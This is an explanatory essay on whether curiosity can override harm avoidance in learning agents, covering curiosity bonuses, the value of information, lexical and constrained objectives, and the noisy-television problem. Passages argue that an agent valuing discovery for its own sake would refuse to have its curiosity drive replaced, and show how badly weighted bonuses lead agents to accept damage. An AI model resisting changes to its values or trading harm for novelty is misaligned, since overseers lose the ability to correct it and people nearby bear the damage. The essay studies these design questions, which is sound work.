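# Can curiosity override the avoidance of harm? Exploration and goal priority in learning agents

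## What do curiosity, pain and goal dominance mean in a learning agent?

A learning agent is a system that acts, observes the results, and changes its later actions accordingly. The term covers animals, people, robots and game-playing programs. An agent usually starts with little knowledge of its surroundings and can learn some things only by trying them. A wheeled robot that has never driven on gravel learns how gravel behaves by driving on it, and it may tip over. Exploration means acting to learn about the environment when another action looks better given what the agent already knows. It can hurt the agent or anyone nearby.

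Finding things out and avoiding harm can therefore conflict. Does the wish to know ever override the wish to avoid harm, and what determines whether it does? One argument is that it never can, because an agent explores only to serve goals it already has. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "curiosity", "pain" and "override" mean, and the literature uses each of these words in more than one sense.

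### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the set-up as a loop. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a building, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's only objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. It isn't told which actions achieve this, so it has to find out by trying them.

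A policy is the agent's rule for choosing. For each state it gives an action, or a probability for each available action. An agent that follows a policy receives a stream of rewards $R_0, R_1, R_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns. A policy's expected value is the average of those returns, weighted by probability, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value.

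A single state also has a value, which is the expected return from that state onwards. A state can give little reward itself and still have a high value, because rewards regularly follow it. A far-sighted agent may therefore accept a penalty for opening a door to reach the rewards behind it.

An agent exploits its knowledge when it takes the action it currently rates best. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that only exploits sees just a small part of its environment and so makes poor decisions. If it instead spends its time exploring the parts it knows least, it misses out on reward. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

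### A robot at a door

Suppose a robot has a task worth 10 units of reward, and next to its workplace is a room it has never entered. There is a one-in-five chance that the room holds a tool that would raise the task's reward to 30. Entering also carries an independent one-in-ten chance of damage, which subtracts 20 units in a mild case and 100 in a severe one. A damaged robot can still complete the task and receive its full reward. The robot knows all these odds but doesn't know whether the tool is there.

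Measuring all the amounts on one scale is a design decision, because it assumes that enough task reward can make up for a damaged robot.

### Three ways into the room

The robot may go in by chance. Under the simplest exploration rule, called ε-greedy, an agent usually takes the action it rates best but picks one at random with a small probability ε, such as 0.1. Amin and colleagues class such methods as undirected because they don't use any knowledge of what the agent has yet to learn. They warn that in robotics these methods can select the same unsafe action repeatedly. Random choice produces information, but it isn't curiosity, since the same draw could send the robot back into a room it had already searched.

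Or the robot may go in because the tool would help with the task. This is instrumental curiosity, which means seeking information because it helps reach some other goal. It is measured by the value of information, which is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. If no possible answer would change the decision, the value is zero.

Such bookkeeping may still lead to discoveries nobody could have foreseen. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligent AI, gives the example of a person who digs on a whim at an oddly discoloured patch of ground and finds treasure. It argues that a mind without whims could notice that investigations like this have sometimes been worthwhile, and adopt a rule of looking at odd patches whenever looking takes little effort.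 That seems right, though it assumes the mind has enough past cases to generalise from.

The remaining possibility is terminal curiosity, which means valuing information or novelty for its own sake. A robot with enough of it would enter the room even if it were certain there was no tool inside. The two kinds of curiosity can look identical from the outside. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade.

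In ordinary language, "curiosity" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Friedman (2026), in *The Examined Life*, notes a narrow use that covers only an interest in a question for its own sake, but adopts a broad one that covers any state in which a question arises for someone. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes curiosity as something people care about for its own sake, as an evolved drive, and as a set of useful behaviours. An AI system probably needs the behaviours, but it does not follow that it will care about knowledge as an end.

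One commenter on the essay objected that this describes a finished planner but not how an agent becomes one, and that a drive to explore is a very effective way for a learner to improve before it can plan well. The objection has some merit, since designers of learning agents have used such a drive.

The device is the curiosity bonus, extra reward that designers give an agent for novel, surprising or informative experience. In the notation of *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent receives

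$$r = r^e + \eta\, r^i$$

where $r^e$ is the reward for the task, $r^i$ the bonus, and $\eta$ a scaling factor that designers can shrink over time. They add it mostly where task rewards are rare. Aubret and colleagues cite the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player earns nothing until it finds an object or reaches an exit. An agent exploring at random almost never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from.

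Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Intrinsic motivation with multi-objective reinforcement learning*, observe that designers nearly always intend the bonus to help the agent achieve some primary objective. But the agent's objective counts the bonus as reward in its own right, so an agent that maximises the sum will give up task reward for novelty whenever the bonus is large enough. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns that a bonus that never fades may pull the trained policy away from the best one.

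A bonus for surprise also doesn't guarantee learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that must choose between checking whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a display of random digits switched on. Rewards for hard-to-predict observations favour the display, even though the agent can learn nothing from the digits.

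### Pain as a penalty, pain as a limit

A pain signal is a number that marks damage. Designers can add it to the agent's other rewards as a negative reward, or they can limit it with a constraint. In the first case, a robot that gets 30 for a task and loses 20 for a dent ends with 10, so the penalty's effect depends on the size of the other rewards. In the second, the pain signals add up to a separate total, and the agent maximises its reward among the policies that keep this total below a set limit. How much the damage matters then depends on that limit, whatever the rewards are.

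Neither design implies that the agent feels anything. Sutton and Barto compare rewards to pleasure and pain in a biological system, but only as an analogy. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that even in animals, pain probably began as something like a thermostat, a reflex that jerked a limb away from whatever was damaging it, perhaps without involving a brain. It also cites Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players with no pleasure or pain in its workings.

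Whether some artificial learners might have experiences that matter morally is a separate and disputed question. Reducing Suffering's *Ethical Issues in Artificial Reinforcement Learning* takes the possibility seriously enough to call for more humane training methods. The conflict between exploration and harm doesn't depend on the answer, because a penalty of 20 has the same effect on the robot's choice whether or not the robot has such experiences.

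### Permanent goals and exploratory goals

A permanent goal is one that the agent holds throughout its existence, such as the robot's goal of avoiding damage. An exploratory goal is a temporary goal of finding something out, which the agent drops once it has the answer or the answer is no longer worth pursuing. For example, the robot drops the goal of learning what is in the room once it has looked, or once the task is finished and a tool would be no use. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) describes this sort of curiosity, in which a learner heads directly for a situation it recognizes as unknown, whereas most artificial agents rely on random actions to come across new situations.

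We can't tell how strong a goal is from how long it lasts or from whether it is terminal, meaning valued for its own sake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on how decision systems represent what they value, gives the example of a man with penicillin that would save his sister's life. He values her life for its own sake, but he would withhold the drug if saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her life is still a terminal value for him, even though other values outweigh it in that case.

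Terminal curiosity can also be permanent. An agent might have a lasting appetite for novelty that generates a series of temporary exploratory goals. The argument that curiosity must always serve the permanent goals sounds much less reassuring if curiosity is one of them.

### Prices, ranks and limits

Goal dominance means that one goal determines the agent's choice whenever it conflicts with another, however strong the other is. Whether an agent has a dominant goal depends on how its design combines goals.

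The commonest method is a weighted sum. Write $J_{\text{task}}$, $J_{\text{know}}$ and $J_{\text{harm}}$ for the task reward, the terminally valued knowledge and the harm that a policy $\pi$ produces on average. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) = J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + \beta\, J_{\text{know}}(\pi) - \lambda\, J_{\text{harm}}(\pi)$$

with fixed weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$. This gives every harm a price, and a large enough gain can pay it. If the tool raised the robot's task to 3,000 instead of 30, the robot would go in even in the severe version. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safer learning, makes the same point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is the better policy.

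A weighted sum can give the same result as dominance when the gains from knowledge and task together have an upper bound, and any two policies that differ in expected harm differ by at least some minimum amount. A large enough $\lambda$ then makes the less harmful policy always score higher. But the designer has to know both the bound and the minimum in advance, and usually does not. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

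Lexical priority ranks goals instead of trading them off against each other. A lower goal counts only among options that are equally good for the higher one, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define it as a process that starts with all policies, keeps those that do best on the first goal, then keeps those among them that do best on the second, and continues down the list. They illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in which no amount of obedience makes up for injuring a human. They say that, in general, a ranking like this can't be written as a single reward in a straightforward way.

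If avoiding damage ranks first, the robot stays out of the room in both versions, and would stay out even for a tool worth 3,000, because every policy that enters the room has higher expected damage than one that stays out. This is complete goal dominance, and it comes from the ranking rather than from anything special about pain. If the designer ranked knowledge first, the robot would accept any amount of damage for the smallest discovery.

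A constraint sets a limit instead. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + \beta\, J_{\text{know}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{harm}}(\pi) \le d$$

where the designer chooses the threshold $d$. This is the constrained Markov decision process, which Ray and colleagues proposed as the standard formalism for safe exploration. It remains in use: *SGPC* (2026), which presents a new method for training agents under safety limits, starts from the same formulation.

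A constraint makes avoiding harm dominant only at the limit $d$. The agent cannot choose a policy that exceeds $d$, however large the reward. Below $d$, harm has no effect on its choice, so it will accept harm right up to the limit for a trivial gain in knowledge. The limit also usually applies to an average. Suppose the designer caps the robot's chance of damage at 5 per cent. Entering the room carries a 10 per cent chance, so always entering would break the cap. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin and enters only on heads, it meets the cap exactly, but it still runs the full 10 per cent risk each time it enters.

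Lexical priority has no such allowance, since it minimizes expected harm. If every available policy has expected harm above $d$, the constrained problem has no solution, but a lexical agent still picks the least harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer doesn't need to know beforehand what level of safety the environment allows.

Penalties, ranks and limits all describe the policy an agent should eventually learn, but the agent has to act before it has learned it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained formalism does not by itself provide a way to stay within the limit during exploration. For lexical ranking, Skalse and colleagues prove that one family of their algorithms converges to the correctly ranked policy, but the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and they offer no guarantee of safety while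 it learns. A robot trained this way would have to enter the room many times before it learned to rank avoiding damage above everything else.

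## Why would an agent choose not to find something out?

The simplest argument that curiosity cannot override a permanent goal concerns an agent whose curiosity is purely instrumental, meaning that it explores only because what it learns may serve goals it already has. It scores a plan to explore like any other plan, by how well it expects the plan to serve those goals, counting damage as well as benefits. If it expects exploring to harm its permanent goals more than the information would help them, it picks another plan. A stronger wish to know only reflects an expectation that the knowledge will be more useful, which the score already counts.

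This argument for subordination is valid, but its conclusion is only that an exploratory goal can never override the agent's permanent goals taken together. Avoiding harm may be just one of those goals, and achieving the others may be worth some harm.

Even an agent whose one permanent goal is to avoid pain will sometimes risk pain to learn, because what it learns can spare it more pain later. Suppose a robot has to press a switch once a day for 100 days. A familiar switch always causes 1 unit of pain. An untried switch causes either 0 or 5 units every time, with equal probability. For a single day the familiar switch is the better choice, because the untried one causes 2.5 units on average. But over the 100 days, a robot that always presses the familiar switch suffers 100 units, while one that tries the other switch once and then keeps to whichever is better suffers 52 on average.

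### What an answer is worth

The value of information puts a number on the benefit. Let $s$ stand for a possible state of the world, $a$ for an action, $U(a,s)$ for how well that action serves the agent's permanent goals in that state, and $P$ for the agent's probabilities. An agent that decides at once can expect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\, U(a,s)$$

An agent that first makes an observation with possible results $e$, and then decides, can expect

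$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\, \max_a \sum_s P(s \mid e)\, U(a,s)$$

The value of information is $V_{\text{look}} - V_{\text{now}}$. If looking has an expected penalty $C$, the agent should look only when the value of information is greater than $C$.

The formulas differ in where the maximum appears. An agent that decides immediately must choose one action for all possible results, while an agent that looks first can choose a different action for each. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard used this difference to calculate what a construction company should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before submitting its own.

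The robot at the door has a one-in-five chance of finding a tool. It can work as usual and earn 10, or it can plan its work around the tool, which we assume earns 30 if the tool is there and nothing if it isn't. Without looking, the second plan earns only 6 on average, so the robot works as usual and $V_{\text{now}}$ is 10. If it looks first, it earns 30 one time in five and 10 otherwise, so $V_{\text{look}}$ is 14. Looking therefore gains the robot 4 on average, before subtracting anything it loses by looking.

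In both versions, the information in the room is worth 4 units, and entering carries a one-in-ten chance of damage. In the mild version, damage subtracts 20, so the expected loss is 2, the net value of looking is +2, and the robot goes in. In the severe version, damage subtracts 100, so the expected loss is 10, the net value is −6, and the robot stays out.

### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of information is never negative when looking is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reports that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

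The proof is that whatever the agent observes, it can still take the action it would have taken without looking. Its best choice after each possible result therefore scores at least as well as that action, so looking scores at least as well on average. In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow compare this with a government that wants to maximise national income. The government will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each US state separately as by choosing one for the whole country.

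The philosopher Brian Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that free information has positive value unless the agent already knows what it will observe, or the same action would be best whatever it observed.

Good's theorem concerns averages, so looking can still turn out badly in a particular case. A robot may glance through a doorway, mistake a shadow for a tool and waste an afternoon. Looking was still the right choice if, given the robot's probabilities beforehand, the expected gain from correct sightings was greater than the expected loss from such mistakes.

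The proof also assumes, as Skyrms points out, that making the observation does not change the relevant facts or the options available afterwards. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's theorem and then choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Skyrms also shows that the requirement about updating can be loosened so that the agent only has to trust the process that will change its mind. Roughly, if it supposes that its later probability for some claim will be 0.7, its present probability for the claim, on that supposition, should also be 0.7. An agent that knows its learning method is unreliable fails even this test.

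### Stopping short of certainty

An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop looking. Suppose a robot must set its grip for a delicate part, and the damage to the part grows with the square of its error. With no practice, the robot expects a loss of 60 from damage. Each practice grip gives it one noisy measurement of the right force and adds a loss of 4 from wear. If the robot's initial uncertainty and the measurement noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, its expected loss from damage after $n$ practice grips is $60/(n+1)$.

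| Practice grips | Expected loss on the part | Gain from the latest grip | Gain minus wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | +26 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | +6 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | +1 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | −1 |

The robot stops after three grips, although it still expects a loss of 15. Four more grips would reduce that loss by 7.5 but add 16 in wear. The robot would need infinitely many grips to be certain. If each grip added 12 in wear, it would stop after one, and if each added 40, it would not practise at all.

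The robot also accepts more wear when the knowledge will stay useful for longer. If the same setting will serve for 100 parts, the expected loss starts at 6,000, and the robot makes 38 practice grips before another is no longer worth the wear. Those grips cause 152 units of wear, far more than the 60 it stood to lose on a single part. An agent that expects to use its knowledge for a long time can have good reason to accept a lot of damage early on.

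*If Anyone Builds It* gives an extreme example of the same logic, an imaginary superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no further improvement, it would switch to the best recipe it had found and never try another.

However, an observation can be worth more than the one before it. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, one of which leads to a charger worth a reward of 100. Its sensor identifies the right corridor 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. One reading raises the robot's expected reward from 50 to 80. A second adds nothing by itself, because the robot keeps its choice if the readings agree and can only guess if they disagree. A third raises the expected reward to 89.6. If each reading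 reduces the reward by 4, three readings leave the robot with 77.6 and one leaves it with 76. An agent that evaluated each reading separately would stop after the first, so it has to evaluate whole plans of exploration, which is much harder to compute.

### Useless answers and expensive ones

An instrumentally curious agent has no reason to give up anything for an answer that would not change its decision, however uncertain that answer is. A robot with no arm to hold a tool gains nothing by learning whether the tool is there. The result of a coin toss in the next building is as uncertain as a yes-or-no question can be, but it is useless for most purposes. Animals don't always follow this rule. In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) cites an experiment in which rhesus monkeys gave up juice to get information they could not use about gambles.

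Other answers would be useful, but the agent can get them only by causing the harm it wants to prevent. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the time comes, he assures Abbott that the match is dry. He knows because he lit it a little while ago to make sure, but that test also used it up.

The robot's room is a less extreme case. Going in reveals whether the tool is there, but it also exposes the robot to damage. If the room had a window, the robot could look first without risking damage and go in only if it saw the tool. In the severe version, going in for a tool it knows is there is worth 30 minus an expected 10 for damage, or 20, compared with the usual 10. With the window, the robot would therefore expect 20 one time in five and 10 otherwise, which averages 12, so the window is worth 2 to it.

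So the robot that refused to go in blind accepts the same one-in-ten risk of severe damage once it has seen the tool. Free information raises its expected score but also its chance of getting hurt, since without the window it would never have gone in. In the mild version, the window makes damage less likely, because the robot goes in only one time in five instead of every time. By Good's theorem, free information raises the agent's expected score, but whether it also reduces damage depends on what the agent would have done without it.

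### Answers that do damage

An agent may avoid information that is easy to get because having it could cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Instructions for making a poison are an obvious example. Information can also endanger the agent that has it. For example, thieves have a reason to steal a robot that has read the combination to a safe. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies to free information, because information isn't free if having it causes harm. An agent that foresees such harm should include it in $C$.

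For people, knowledge can hurt more directly. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein reviewed research on information avoidance, in which people turn down free information. Some patients don't want their test results, and some investors stop checking their accounts when the market falls. This is partly because people care about how their beliefs feel as well as how useful they are. Someone who dreads a diagnosis may put off a test because the wish to avoid a painful answer outweighs the wish to know, even though an early result would help with treatment.

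An agent may also avoid information because it expects to use it badly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor, Khan, is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but then picks the worst available action. Both have reason to decide before seeing the evidence. A dieter may prefer not to know whether there is cake in the fridge for much the same reason.

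An agent that follows evidential decision theory can have a stranger reason to refuse information. The theory rates an action by how well the agent can expect things to go, given that it takes that action. In Newcomb's problem, someone who predicts choices fairly well has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent can take just the closed box or also take an open box holding $1,000. Skyrms adds a free peek into the closed box and supposes that the predictions are just as accurate for agents offered the peek. An evidential agent refuses because, whatever it saw, it would then take both boxes to gain the extra $1,000, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. An agent that considers only what its actions cause has no such reason to refuse, because peeking can't remove the money.

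An agent that chooses not to learn something can sometimes still get the benefit of knowing it. Ahmed and Salow argue that a decision-maker needs its action to depend on the true answer, which it can sometimes arrange without learning that answer. In their example, a gambler programs a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, which the gambler may never find out. Similarly, a robot could have a lock that opens a safe only for an authorised user, without ever holding the combination.

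### Risk and misleading evidence

Ahmed and Salow prefer this principle to Good's because they think looking can fail to connect the action with the answer. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. A glance is reliable only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Now suppose the viewer can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, she gives each a 50% chance of winning, so she buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she still considers possible are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the bet on odd and loses. She can work this out in advance, so she is better off not looking.

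The example requires that the viewer can't tell exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that a glance had left only 52, 53 and 54 open, she could infer that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that this point is disputed, and claim only that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on how that dispute is resolved. A robot that logs its sensor readings mostly avoids the problem, because it has a record of the exact reading and can account for the sensor's usual error.

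Risk aversion is a more practical reason to refuse information. Good's theorem still holds under ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before, because the agent still maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different kind, in which the agent considers how widely a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as their average utility.

The Allais paradox shows how this can make free information unwelcome. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and you can choose to receive either $5 million if it is from 2 to 11 or $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. Both options are unlikely to pay, and most people choose the $5 million. Now suppose that every number from 12 to 100 pays $1 million under either option. The second option now guarantees $1 million, while the first still carries a 1 per cent chance of nothing, and most people choose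 the second.

Suppose you can learn whether the number is above 11 before making either choice. If it is, your two options pay the same. If it isn't, the original and changed offers both become a choice between a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. You cannot then prefer the gamble under one offer and the certain million under the other. So under at least one offer, the information would leave you willing to take the option you now reject, and by your current preferences, it could not bring any gain to make up for that. Ahmed and Salow conclude that people with these preferences should sometimes decline free information.

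Buchak similarly argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it isn't rational to seek more evidence before a decision if the possible gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence will mislead. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable by the standards of enquiry as well as on practical grounds.

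Critics answer that such preferences leave people open to exploitation, because a bookmaker could charge them a dollar to withhold information they could have had for free. Ahmed and Salow don't take a side. The result is still a warning for designers, because a robot with this sort of caution might turn down a free safety check.

### Does a capable mind need a drive to know?

The argument for subordination assumes that the agent wants information only as a means to its other goals. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that a very capable AI could be like that. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares compares curiosity to a survival instinct. A machine that has to fetch coffee will avoid trucks because being hit would stop it from fetching the coffee. It can work this out without a survival instinct, and it could also work out which surprises to investigate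 without enjoying discovery.

They add in their online supplement that calculating the value of information should work better than a curiosity drive. Human curiosity is poorly matched to what is useful to know. For a long time people thought an angry Thor was a great explanation of lightning, while students today are often bored by the mathematics that explains it. They also argue that an AI without a curiosity drive would have no reason to give itself one. An AI that only wanted to fill the universe with titanium cubes would expect to make fewer of them if it spent resources on enjoying discovery.

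A long comment on Soares's essay goes further and treats curiosity as a response to particular circumstances. Curiosity is useful only when the world contains novelty that an agent can learn from and the agent has a memory and enough time left to use what it learns. A fleet of robots that pooled their experience might need no curious members. Each could act on one fixed hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the whole fleet could learn from the result. The fleet would still be exploring, but it would lose robots in the process.

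The main reply is that a drive to explore helps a learner before it can plan well, because calculating the value of information takes a model of the world that a beginner doesn't have yet. Nagel compares two game-playing programs that learned without any reward for curiosity. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, where a game usually lasts about 40 moves a side and the result soon shows how good the moves were. Its successor MuZero scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training, while an average human scores about 4,700. Random play reaches the first reward in that game only about once in 500,000 attempts, but agents with a curiosity bonus did well.

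These results date from 2018 to 2020 and can't be used to judge what current systems can do, but rare rewards make learning hard for animals too. Nagel thinks this is why evolution made learning rewarding in itself. Food and mates are scarce, and an animal that learned only from them would rarely put together the long chains of behaviour needed to get them.

On her account, evolution did this by making surprise rewarding, because surprise usually means the animal is gaining knowledge. She compares this appetite for surprise to thirst, which keeps the body's fluids in balance by making drinking pleasant. In diseases that disrupt thirst, the urge to drink no longer matches the body's need for water. Similarly, an animal will sometimes seek surprise when the knowledge is of no use.

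Something similar could happen in an AI. If exploring raises an agent's score during training, training will favour agents that explore, whether they do so because they have calculated that it raises their score or because they have come to value it for its own sake. While exploring is useful, their scores don't distinguish the two kinds of agent. The difference appears later, when exploring no longer helps or has begun to cause harm.

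The supplement partly concedes this. It says that large language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. It adds that such drives would very likely not be exactly like human curiosity, and that an AI might well replace them with a more efficient calculation if it could.

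That last step is the weakest part of their case. An agent that valued discovery for its own sake would foresee that the replacement would lead to less discovery and would turn it down, by the same reasoning they apply to titanium cubes. The replacement makes sense only for an agent that values its curiosity as a means to something else. A commenter who told Soares that powerful minds will have curiosity drives by default also went beyond the evidence. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the designers added the curiosity bonus themselves, so the agents' success shows that such a drive can help a learner, but not how often one would arise in training unless designers add it.

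The argument for subordination therefore holds only for some agents, depending on what their training has led them to value. In the severe version of the room, looking has a net value of −6 for a robot that wants only the tool. A robot that valued seeing somewhere new at 7 for its own sake would go in.

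## Can a reward for curiosity outweigh a penalty for harm?

When designers add a curiosity bonus to a robot's ordinary reward, they can unintentionally make the robot value novelty for its own sake. The bonus can then offset the penalty for damage, just as task reward can.

### The condition for override

Let $\Delta T$, $\Delta B$ and $\Delta H$ stand for the extra task reward, bonus and harm that an agent expects from exploring, compared with the best thing it could do instead. If the designers weight the bonus by $\eta$ and the harm by $\lambda$, the agent explores when

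$$\Delta T + \eta\,\Delta B - \lambda\,\Delta H > 0$$

which is the same as

$$\eta\,\Delta B > \lambda\,\Delta H - \Delta T$$

The right-hand side is the loss the agent would expect from exploring without a bonus. If it is negative, exploring is worthwhile even without the bonus. If it is positive, the agent would stay away based on its other goals alone, but a bonus larger than the expected loss overrides them.

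Suppose both weights are 1. In the severe version of the robot's room, going in had a net value of −6, so the robot goes in only if the bonus is above 6. If it then finds the room empty, any further visit would provide no useful information but would still have an expected loss of 10 from damage, so the robot goes back only if the bonus is above 10.

This doesn't contradict the argument for subordination, because a lasting bonus makes novelty one of the agent's permanent goals. Designers can build some bonuses so that they cancel out and leave the best policy unchanged, but a plain sum of rewards doesn't guarantee this.

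A far-sighted agent also counts the bonuses it expects later. If the room itself gives no bonus but leads to five safe, unexplored rooms worth 2 each after discounting, their total of 10 is enough to send the robot in. Later bonuses can also make an agent more careful. If damage would stop the robot from collecting 50 units of bonus elsewhere, a one-in-ten chance of damage lowers $\Delta B$ by 5, and the room's bonus would have to exceed 11.

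### How long the override lasts

Suppose the designers give the robot a bonus of $12/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit. The first visit earns 12, so the robot goes in. The second would earn about 8.5, which is less than 10, so the bonus no longer outweighs the penalty and the robot stays out. If the bonus stays at 12 instead, every further visit has a net value of +2 and the robot keeps going in. After ten visits, the chance that it has suffered severe damage at least once is about 65 per cent.

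A bonus that fades can still lead to a lot of harm first. If it starts at 100 and falls as $100/\sqrt{n}$, it stays above 10 for 99 visits. If someone repairs the robot after each accident, the robot will be severely damaged about ten times on average before it stops visiting. A bonus of $100/n$ stays above 10 for only nine visits, with about one case of damage on average. The designers therefore need to know how fast the bonus fades as well as where it starts.

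These calculations also assume that the robot knows the odds of harm. A learner that has never come to harm may estimate $\Delta H$ as zero, and then the penalty doesn't deter it.

### How designers compute the bonus

The simplest bonuses shrink as the agent visits a state more often. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two formulas from earlier research, $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of times the agent has visited the state. Counting works for a small grid, but an agent that sees through a camera almost never receives exactly the same picture twice, so nearly every state would have a count of one. Pseudo-counts instead estimate how common similar states have been, so a slightly different view of a familiar room still counts as familiar.

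Another approach rewards the agent for failing to predict what happens next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a well-known version from two neural networks. The first looks at the pictures before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. To do this, it learns to turn each picture $s$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, that keeps whatever helps to identify the action. The second network takes the numbers for the current picture, together with the chosen action, and predicts the numbers for the next picture. The bonus grows with the squared distance between its prediction $\hat\phi$ and the actual result:

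$$r^i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Both networks then learn from what happened. Their predictions improve wherever the agent has spent time, so the bonus there shrinks and the agent can get a larger one elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, which computes the bonus without predicting the future. A target network with fixed random weights turns each picture into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the pictures the agent has seen, and the bonus is its squared error. The error is large for unfamiliar pictures because the predictor hasn't been trained on anything like them.

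They checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then tested it on new images of that other digit. The error was smaller when the training mixture contained more examples of that digit.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent averaged 8,152 points, well above the average human score, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus averaged 2,497.

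A bonus for learning progress depends on how much the agent's predictions improve. If an experience reduces the prediction error from 10 to 7, the agent earns a bonus of 3, and if the error stays at 10, it earns nothing. The idea dates from 1991 but has been hard to put into practice. Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and Burda and colleagues found that existing methods required too much computation to use on a large scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a newer method called learning progress monitoring and cites evidence that people naturally track their own learning progress when they explore.

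### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction error fades only if the agent can learn to predict better. The display of random digits described earlier is a version of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent keeps earning a bonus for watching static and may stop exploring anything else.

When the bonus rewards prediction error, randomness can make a temporary override permanent. Suppose the robot's dangerous room contains a lamp that is on or off at random each time the robot enters. If the robot codes "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, its best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every visit. If the designers multiply that error by 48 to get the bonus, the robot receives 12 each time it enters. A bonus for learning progress would fall to zero once the robot had settled on 0.5, because its predictions could not improve.

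The bonuses respond differently to the lamp and to a screen of static, on which no picture ever repeats.

| Basis of the bonus | Random lamp | Screen of static |
|---|---|---|
| Exact visit counts | Fades, because there are only two states | Persists, because every picture is a new state |
| Error in predicting the raw picture | Persists | Persists |
| Pathak and colleagues' prediction error | Fades, unless the robot's own action switches the lamp | Fades, unless the robot's own action changes the picture |
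| Random network distillation | Fades | May fade slowly, because every picture is new to the predictor |
| Learning progress | Fades | Fades, if the agent can measure its progress accurately |

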